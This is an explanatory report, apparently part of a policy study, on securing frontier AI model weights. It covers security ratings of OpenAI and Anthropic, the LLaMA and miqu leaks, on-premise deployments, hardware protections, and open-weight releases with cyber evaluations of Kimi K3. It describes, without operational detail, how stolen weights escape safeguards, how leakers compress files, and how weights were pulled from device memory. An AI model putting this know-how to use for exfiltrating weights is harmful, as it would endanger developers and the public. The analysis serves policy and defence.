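On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources for the rating were two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

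The reviews are thin evidence for an exact rating, because outside reviewers can miss both good defences and serious holes. The main conclusion about Anthropic does not depend on them, however, because the company had said much the same in its August 2026 risk report. According to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws, and says no frontier developer can yet withstand either group. Anthropic has no internal access to its competitors, so the reviews remain the better evidence for OpenAI.

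Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale, which is easy to confuse with RAND's. RAND's SL3 covers insiders such as disgruntled employees, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. If Anthropic's defences match its stated aims and go no further, "just below SL3" is about right.

The term "insider" may also include people who don't work for the AI developer. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that weights can be no more secure than the cloud companies that host them. Jason Clinton, a senior security officer at Anthropic, replied that the company had since excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it plans for. The poster took this to mean that Anthropic counts executives at its cloud providers as sophisticated insiders, even though it has no authority over them as an employer.

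The risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access, hardware security keys, and a rule that only approved programs may run. In RAND's levels, hardware keys appear at SL2, approval by several people at SL3, and a strict list of approved programs at SL4. Anthropic has therefore already started on some of the measures against states, which go beyond SL3. How well the controls work is harder to judge, because the company attached caveats to six of the ten and removed those caveats from the public version without identifying which six.

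Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder, ai.rud.is reports. Developers keep adding data centres from providers whose security varies, and each one is another place to attack. Models are also improving faster than defences, so more attackers will be able to do what few can now. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Breaking into a company is only one step towards stealing its weights. But RAND matched security measures to attackers in 2024, and if a good model lets a small firm do what once took a large team, SL3 will need some measures that RAND reserved for higher levels. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, and developers have the best models first.

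The companies have started to prepare for spies as well as criminals. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. RAND's higher levels call for this experience, because state hackers use methods that people from commercial security have rarely seen. But hiring is one of the cheaper steps, and a former intelligence officer can do little to secure a data centre that the company built for speed and convenience.

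### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without most of its safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but they also use classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and they close the accounts of customers who misuse the model. Copying the weights does not copy the classifiers or the account controls. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights. The company offers Fable 5 to the general public with broader classifiers and Mythos 5 only by invitation, so anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model.

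A stolen access key is much less useful than stolen weights, because a developer can revoke the key but not a copy of the weights. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several models, including a restricted preview of Mythos. The key worked for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights.

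A thief may also obtain models that no customer can buy. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2 that was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for programming and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Theft is one of the few ways to get such a system, since waiting for public models or copying their answers gives no direct access to it. Rules that slow public releases widen the gap between what customers can use and what a thief can take.

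The most valuable use of a stolen model may be to help build better ones. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes as a doubling of the pace of progress. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold by 15 July 2026, though it agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk at the time was low. A model that nearly doubles the speed of research at Anthropic would also be very valuable to a competing state laboratory. The gain would probably be smaller there, because Anthropic has more chips than most thieves would and has researchers who have learned to work with the model.

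Intelligence agencies have a further motive to steal weights. As Faisal reports, America's National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that recent, undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten the encryption that protects much of the world's data. The companies can keep the discoveries secret, but a thief who had the model that made them could use it to search for them again. This would take time and computing power and might fail, but the prospect would still interest any government that collects other countries' encrypted messages.

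The weights are worth much less commercially. A company that sold access to a stolen model would reveal the theft, and the developer could sue it in any country whose courts would hear the case. The company could use the model secretly for its own work, but then it would earn nothing from customers. The weights also don't contain the data, the code or the failed experiments behind them, so a thief learns few training methods. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the network's design from the structure of the file, which is enough to run the model. To keep up with the developer, the thief would have to steal each new version.

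All this makes a state the most likely thief. It can use a model in secret without needing to make money from it, and it already pays for most of what the operation requires. A state that keeps a stock of hacking tools pays far less for one more operation than the tools' market price. RAND points out that people often judge an attack by that price, such as half a million dollars for a way into a popular web browser. Anthropic expects the temptation to steal weights to grow, because stricter checks on customers and better defences against copying a model's answers make the alternatives more expensive.

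### What the absence of known thefts shows

There is still no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. A year after the period that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covered, news coverage of the security reviews describes theft as a possibility. RAND does mention one clear case, and arguably a second, in which people with legitimate access irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time.

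An absence of reported thefts is more reassuring if thefts usually become public. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some state has stolen a frontier model. Hearing of no thefts should lower that estimate to 9 per cent if 90 per cent of such thefts become public, but only to 44 per cent if 20 per cent do.

For states, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also gives examples of states that used new kinds of attack for years or decades before anyone else discovered them. A victim that detects a theft may keep quiet to avoid alarming investors, and its government may not want the thief to know that the theft was detected.

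The lack of public reports is fairly good evidence that no criminal gang has stolen and kept frontier weights. A gang would probably try to sell the model, demand a ransom or post it online, and each of these would attract attention. The lack of reports also fits with the companies being near SL3. It is poor evidence about intelligence services, however, so a regime that relied on public reports to detect failures of its controls would learn only of thefts by less capable groups.

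### Could developers do much more now?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do "a lot more" about security and that governments should require it. Faisal adds that Neuberger thinks the companies' spending on cybersecurity does not match the risks they describe.

The case for patience starts with RAND's own assessment in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that some of its measures could take years to put in place, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. SL4 is less extreme, but a company may have to rebuild parts of its data centres to reach it, because it can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points.

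Securing model weights takes money and can slow a company's work. Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models, because researchers need to experiment on the models they study and every approval or locked room delays them. A company that accepts the delay alone may fall behind its competitors.

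None of this explains why a leading developer would still be short of SL3 more than two years after RAND published its list. RAND's experts disagreed only about the details of SL3, and the measures it requires relied on technology that already existed. Neuberger's claim is therefore convincing for SL3 and for the parts of SL4 that need only money and discipline, such as vetting investors or testing the defences with people who know how intelligence agencies work. It would be much less convincing if it meant that companies could reach SL5 soon. But because SL5 takes so long to reach, companies have reason to begin early, and RAND advises a company that must climb several levels in a few years to start on the slow measures while it finishes the easy ones. The fear of falling behind also supports Neuberger's call for a legal requirement, since a rule that slowed every developer equally would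 put none at a disadvantage, at least within the countries that adopted it.

Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers by the time its models reach the early-warning threshold for automated research, according to the passage that thezvi quotes. If METR is right that the July models may already have crossed that threshold, the projects may already be late. Even on schedule, they would only explore ways to stop such attackers, and Anthropic would still have to build any defenses they identified.

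A regulator could help developers reach SL5 sooner by restricting how they use a model. RAND's plan for SL5 keeps weights on a network with no outside connection except when they are serving customers, and serving customers securely is the part that most needs new technology. A licence could forbid it and require a dangerous model to stay in an isolated building, where a small staff would use it for approved research. The developer would lose the income meant to pay for training and would probably resist. Without such a rule, or a large improvement in security, a regulator who licenses a frontier model in 2026 has to assume that a determined foreign state can steal it.

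## Leaks from insiders, partners and deployed hardware

Weights can also get out without a break-in. A developer has to let some of its staff and its cloud providers hold copies, and it sometimes gives copies to researchers or customers. If any of them passes the weights on without the developer's consent, that is a leak rather than a theft, because the source had a right to the copy.

Leaks also usually have different results from thefts. A state that steals a model keeps quiet about it and gains an advantage over everyone who lacks it. Leaked models tend to end up online, where everyone can get them at once, including small groups that could never have stolen them. The regulator finds out about such a leak, but too late to recover the copies. A leak can also have the same effect as a theft, as when an employee secretly sells the weights to one foreign buyer.

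A developer's own staff are the obvious risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that many people end up with access to the weights because training a large language model takes many teams. It recommends limiting access to people who need it, for only as long as they need it, and having a dedicated team watch for unusual use. But the two best-known leaks came from outsiders with whom a developer had chosen to share the weights.

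### LLaMA (2023)

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the code but gave the weights only to people who applied for them. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta said it would decide on applications case by case, and that applicants could come from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories. The licence allowed only noncommercial use.

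The restriction lasted a week. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, dates the leak to 3 March. Someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model spread quickly from there through torrents. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete.

The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula 6ND, that took about 5.5×10^23 FLOP, which would have taken the eight-GPU server from the earlier example seven years. At two bytes per weight, the file is 130 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in 17 minutes.

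On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice asking GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to take down a project that helped people download the model. GitHub applied the notice to the project and its copies, 403 in all. Eleven weeks later the two senators who led the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Meta that the full model was available to anyone in the world, without monitoring or oversight. A takedown notice can get a file removed by a hosting company that obeys copyright law, but it does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. On 18 July Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

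After the leak became known, Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. The senators thought Meta should have expected the leak. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model through a programming interface instead.

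Sharing a model's weights with many people can make a leak likely even when each person is unlikely to leak them. Suppose a developer shares the weights with 500 people and each has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking them. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is 63 per cent. Vetting that halved the risk per person would still leave it at 39 per cent. The developer could instead give researchers access through an interface, so that they never hold the file, but some kinds of research need the weights themselves.

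Acting faster than Meta did might not have helped. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded and reposted it. Although this was a mistaken release and not a leak, it shows how little time a developer has to withdraw a model before copies spread.

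### The "miqu" model (2024)

In January 2024 a model called miqu appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, explained that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. Before that, the model's quality had made people wonder where it came from, and some suspected Mistral of planting it, since the company often released models without announcing them. In a post quoted by TechBriefly (2024), Mensch said Mistral had made the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

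Mistral's selected customers were a much narrower group than Meta's applicants and had a business relationship to lose, but an employee of one customer still leaked the model. A developer has little say over whom its partners hire or how they store files, so a government that licenses a developer on condition that it protects its weights would have to extend the condition to everyone who receives a copy. However, Mensch called miqu an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", so the case is weak evidence of how customers would treat a model that the developer was seriously trying to protect.

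The leaked copy was quantised, meaning someone had rounded off the weights to make the file smaller. The Decoder reports that it still matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early tests, and that in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight but only 35 at half a byte. Anyone designing security measures that rely on file size, such as limits on outgoing data, has to assume that a leaker will compress the model first.

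Mistral had also watermarked the copy by hiding an identifying mark in the model, which may be how it worked out which customer was responsible. A watermark can deter an employee who fears getting caught, and it helps the developer learn whom to stop trusting. But it does not get the model back, and a foreign buyer who plans to use the weights in secret has no reason to worry about it.

### More places to run a model

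A regime that controls only training lets developers run their finished models wherever they like. Training takes place at a few very large sites, which inspectors already visit, but customers are in many places, and every group of machines that serves them needs the weights in memory. As a model becomes more popular, more buildings hold a copy and more administrators work on the machines.

Customers usually choose a rented cloud. In May 2024 Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave its employees a version of ChatGPT that ran in its own section of Microsoft's cloud. Sandia Lab News reports that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the employees' questions or the answers. The arrangement keeps the customer's data from the developer, but the model's weights are still in a third company's data centre.

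Los Alamos, another of the weapons laboratories, has the weights of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on its own premises. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an article for Vox, reports that OpenAI brought them there in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. OpenAI had announced an agreement to install a model of this series on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running there on a classified network. The laboratory's statement does not describe the delivery, so the details about the briefcases and guards come only from Keating.

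This is probably a safer place to keep weights than an ordinary commercial data centre. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, an arrangement that RAND recommends only at its highest security level. Scientists use o3 by typing questions at their desks and getting answers back, so only the people who run the machine can copy the file. But the isolation that keeps hackers out also prevents OpenAI from switching the model off or deleting it remotely, so the company has to rely on the laboratory.

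An international regime faces a greater difficulty, because no government is likely to let foreign inspectors into a nuclear weapons laboratory. A rival could not tell how many copies of the model were there or what they were doing. Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each of which includes a GPU, so the laboratory could run many copies of a large model without breaking a rule that covers only training.

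One such site can also lead to others. Keating reports that several unclassified research projects lost access to Venado when Los Alamos moved it to the classified network. This was a big reason the laboratory planned two more machines for AI, one for weapons research and one for less secret work.

Private customers may also want the weights on their premises. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn up with more than twenty leaders in industry, government and research, mentions companies that have to keep their data in house and internet providers that could run servers close to users for faster answers. In both cases the developer's model would run on machines that somebody else owns and can open.

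### Chips that contain the model

In all these places the weights are still a file that the machine loads into memory. Some newer designs build the model into the hardware. In compute-in-memory chips, the cells that store the weights also do the multiplication, which avoids the delay of fetching the weights. A more radical design makes the weights a permanent part of the circuit, so the chip can run only one model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper on the future of computer design, calls this "a true physical moat" and compares it to Intel's chip fabrication, where the intellectual property is part of the manufacturing process.

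If the comparison is right, such chips would remove much of the problem with training controls. Anyone who wanted another copy of a model that existed only as circuitry would have to manufacture a chip or buy one. A government could count the chips and restrict their sale, as it can with other chips.

Selling a device that contains the model gives the buyer a physical copy of it. The buyer can keep the device for years, take it apart, and buy another if the first attempt ruins it. Every unit contains the same weights, so one successful extraction is enough to produce a file that anyone can copy. The extracted weights may not need to be exact, since the miqu model still performed well after its weights were rounded.

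Engineers have long been able to recover the contents of simple chips with fixed memory by stripping away the layers and photographing them under a microscope. Doing this to a leading-edge chip with billions of weights would be far harder, and the comparison with Intel does not show whether a state could manage it. Weights could also leak from the factory, because the company that makes the chip must have them if they are part of the circuit layout.

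The evidence is better for ordinary small devices that load their weights from memory. *Tessera* (2026), a paper on protecting models in products such as self-driving vehicles, describes a test on the Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer. The researchers recovered all the weights of three models from the device's main memory without exploiting any flaw in its software. According to the paper, such devices are harder to protect than a cloud because the owner has physical access to them and can, for instance, attach a probe to the memory.

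Its proposed remedy is to keep the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypt them only inside the processor, just before use. This would close the route that the researchers used. By the paper's projection, the device could still read its memory at 98.4 per cent of the peak rate. The projection does not cover how well the processor would withstand someone who opened it.

The models in that test were tiny, and a frontier model would not fit on such a device. For now the risk is mostly to less capable models, but it will grow as developers fit more ability into fewer weights. Developers also cannot correct a model built into permanent circuitry, whether or not anyone can extract it. If testers find a year later that it can help someone make a pathogen, the developer can only ask the buyers to send the chips back.

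### Protecting weights on other people's machines

Engineers are working on several ways to let a machine run a model without letting the people around it take the weights.

| Protection | What it should stop | How ready it is | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Hackers and administrators who control the machine's other software | On sale, but hard to use at full scale | The chipmaker and dozens of other components |
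| Model locking | Use or release of the weights outside approved machines | Needs one to five years of research | The key holders and a secure processor beside each chip |
| Models tied to specific hardware | Use of a copied file on any other machine | Lacked working prototypes in 2025 | The chip's ability to keep its identity secret |
| Secure weight modules | Nearly every way of reading the weights, including physical attack | Several years from production | The designer, the factory and the key holders |

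Confidential computing is the furthest along. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the machine. The machine's processor contains an enclave, an area that the rest of the machine cannot read. In a step called attestation, the processor sends the developer a signed statement identifying the program running in the enclave. If it is the right program, the developer releases the key, and the enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.

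Major cloud companies and chipmakers now sell the technology, and Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for serving models. They still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and real systems. Managing the keys is complicated at this scale, chips from different makers have no common form of attestation, and security staff investigating an incident cannot look inside the enclave. Most of the work covers only inference, but training produces intermediate versions of the weights that need protection just as much.

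The bigger weakness is physical access. In 2025, researchers with access to the machines broke current secure enclaves. Gekker and colleagues say that enclaves were never built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. Confidential computing is therefore most useful in a well-guarded data centre, where it protects against remote hackers and dishonest administrators. It is least reliable on a customer's own premises, even though the developer has the greatest need for it there.

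Using enclaves might even increase the number of leaks. Gekker and colleagues see an advantage in letting developers run closed models on hardware they do not own, which could put the weights at more sites. If enclaves cut the risk of a leak at each site to a tenth, but a developer then used twenty times as many sites, the overall risk would roughly double.

Model locking begins earlier, during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a secure processor that controls everything going into and out of a GPU and encrypts any weights that leave it. Researchers could train and test the model on those chips, but nobody could run it elsewhere without a key from an oversight body, such as a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators.

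Several parties could also share control of the key. Suppose five parties each hold a part, and any three can unlock the model together. If each party has a 5 per cent chance per year of giving its part away or losing it to a thief, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.1 per cent. Independence is more plausible here than it was for five similar companies, especially if the key holders are rival states. The drawback is that any three can also block a release that everyone else wants.

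Locking fits a training-only regime better than the other protections in the table. The regime already has inspectors at the large training sites, and a licence could require the developer to use locking chips there. Nobody would have to regulate the hardware that runs models elsewhere. But locking restricts only where the weights can go. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prevent the developer from misusing the model internally. A government that took over the developer's building would also have chips already authorised to run the model.

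Barnett and colleagues gave the lowest readiness rating to the idea of tying a model to specific hardware. One way to do this relies on the random differences that manufacturing leaves in every chip. A circuit called a physical unclonable function turns those differences into a fingerprint, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes combining this circuit with compute-in-memory so that the weights work properly only on the matching chip. This would have stopped a leak like miqu, in which an employee posted a file. It would do less against someone who had the matching chip and could open it, because the extracted weights would work on any hardware.

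The most ambitious proposal is a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing inside. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices with fairly simple chips, but this one would need the equivalent of a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues propose that it accept only the few operations needed for inference. The weights would go into a store that the owner can write to only once. The store would connect to the part of the chip that handles questions and answers only through fixed pathways designed to prevent weights from leaking out. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything else.

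The module would also have to detect someone opening it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses memory that wipes itself when someone tampers with it, and sealed enclosures for single chips, servers or whole racks. It says that adapting them for AI chips may take substantial work, partly because the chips produce so much heat. An enclosure has to release that heat without giving an attacker access.

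Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance good enough to stop a state will take between 18 months and four years to develop, according to Gekker and colleagues, who expect the complete module to take several years. Even then, the module would protect only the weights, and a customer could still use its answers to train a similar model. Regulators deciding on licences now cannot count on such a device.

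Gekker and colleagues also think that such modules could help rival states verify each other's promises about where a model runs and who can use it. Each state would then depend on hardware that it cannot open without destroying what is inside. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest publishing the design of similar hardware so that every party can check it. Inspectors could also take apart a few randomly chosen modules before anyone loaded weights onto the rest, though they would have to trust that the factory had built the unopened ones the same way.

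## Open release of weights

Sealed chips and enclaves only help a developer that wants to keep its weights private, and many developers publish theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Most of these models are not fully open source, because the developer keeps the training code and data private. This matters little here, since the weights are enough to run and adapt the model.

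An open release gives outsiders the same file as a theft or a leak would, but the developer usually breaks no law, announces the date in advance and wants as many people as possible to have a copy. The regulator therefore knows which model is out and can test it. People defending against its misuse also get it at the same time as everyone else.

Publishing model weights is as permanent as leaking them. Bengio and colleagues say there is no way to withdraw every copy, although Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, can stop many casual users from downloading the weights by deleting the file.

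The developer also loses the ability to repair the model. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that when weights are published, a fix works only if other people choose to install it, and people who find the flaw useful will not. People also modify models and pass them on, often across borders, which makes their spread and use hard to track, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that users were increasingly publishing altered versions of other people's models.

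Open release is the easiest way for model weights to escape a government's licensing regime to prevent at home. A licence can forbid publication, and a developer cannot publish a model without the regulator finding out. Enforcing the ban requires none of the expensive defences needed to stop spies. Open release is also the hardest to prevent abroad, because a single capable developer in a country outside the regime can publish a model that everyone inside it can then download.

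In July 2026, *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, roughly ranked eight developers by their best model. Moonshot AI (third) and Z.ai (fifth) were publishing their weights, and Alibaba (eighth) had just promised to publish its next large model. The other developers could not keep that level of ability off the internet by keeping their own models private. In the newsletter's view, Chinese companies began publishing because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. A company that is behind the leaders also gives up less revenue by releasing its model, because fewer customers would have paid for it.

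### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, in a file of 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is almost exactly the size of the file in the earlier example, so the model is about as easy to copy and needs about as many chips to run. Its Hugging Face page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips as able to run it.

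Along with the weights of Kimi K3, Moonshot released a technical report, fast code for the attention mechanism, a library that handles communication between the model's experts, and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. A thief who copied only the weights would get none of these, so an open release can leave outsiders better equipped than a theft would.

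K3 came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into an index, ranked it third, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3 did much worse in a test of computer hacking by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were released.

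One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer, and earns credit for the stages it reaches. K3 scored 32 per cent. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open model for hacking, scored 24 per cent. K3 never reached the last stage, which is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

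The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models.

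One success in ten attempts gives only a loose estimate of the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who holds the weights can make all 22 without a company closing their account. However, failed attempts on a real network may alert its defenders, and the simulated network had no defenders. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone has told it to and given it access to the network.

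The agencies tested the American models with their safeguards off to measure the models' maximum ability, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The difference between the help a criminal could get from K3 and from a closed model is therefore smaller than the difference in ability, and K3 may be more useful for some requests.

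Open models have also become better at this work since July. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, reports that in October Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. This was easier than finding new flaws, because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. But this kind of attack could affect ordinary users before they receive the update.

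The K3 assessment gave defenders some warning, but neither agency had authority over a Chinese company's release, and Moonshot published the weights on the day it had promised.

### Measuring the gap

To measure how far open models trail closed ones, researchers usually take an open model, look for the first closed model that did as well, and count the months between the two releases. In an example from *How far behind are open models?*, R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, crossed a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

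Epoch AI compares the general ability of open and closed models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one scale. In May 2026 it found that, since January, the best open models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it had found an average gap of three months, or about 7 points. The measured gap grew slightly, but by less than the uncertainty in the measurements.

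The four-month figure is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Individual models can also be further behind than the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. This is between the scores of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), which suggests a lag of five to eight months. But the uncertainty range for K2.6's score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes both other scores.

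AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap in hacking ability alone. It compares models on 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones. The open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

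CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and reported results for general ability and hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI also has a cyber version of its index, built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test how well a model can construct exploits.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Closed equivalent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models, January to May 2026 | Best closed models at the time | 4 months on average |
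| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
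| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

Lyptus Research, a safety group whose work was reported by The Decoder, used 291 hacking tasks and found a similar lag of about 5.7 months. Since different tests agree so closely, it is fairly safe to say that the lag behind released models was between a few months and about half a year during 2026. This agreement does not show whether open models are catching up in hacking. AISI's figures suggest that they were catching up in early 2026, but Epoch AI's figure from October is at the upper end of AISI's range, and the two used different tests.

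A sudden jump at the frontier also makes these numbers harder to interpret. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest improvements in hacking that AISI had seen. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched a model from February, so its lag was four months. This lag measures the time since closed models reached GLM-5.2's level, and AISI warns that it does not predict how long open models will need to match Mythos Preview.

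Some of the remaining errors make open models look worse than they are. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them. Researchers also tend to test more closed models than open ones, so the first model to reach a given score is more likely to be a closed one that did so by chance. Open models could also look better than they are if their developers train them to do well on popular benchmarks. K3 was close to the frontier on those benchmarks but, according to The Decoder, well behind in mathematics as well as hacking.

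Open models are also cheaper to use once they catch up. A full-length run on the simulated network cost AISI about $85 with either Opus model. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Smaller open models take longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

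### Models that developers have not released

All these measurements start the clock when a closed model comes out. Its developer has had the model for longer than that, so the time between a supervised developer acquiring an ability and the public being able to download it is

measured lag + time the developer had the model before releasing it.

If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, and an open model matches it four months after release, the company had the ability seven months before the open model did. Epoch AI's data show, for example, that OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but released it almost four months later, in April 2025. Some models, perhaps including Anthropic's Model 2, are never released, so the comparison leaves them out. The website Tech Jack Solutions, in a summary of Epoch AI's study from May, says Epoch AI also thinks that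 unreleased models could make the real lag longer than four months.

Open developers also keep models for a while before publishing them. This narrows the gap between what open and closed developers can do internally, which matters to a government judging how close a rival is but not to someone waiting to download the model. AISI treats the wait as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools.

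### How the law treats published weights

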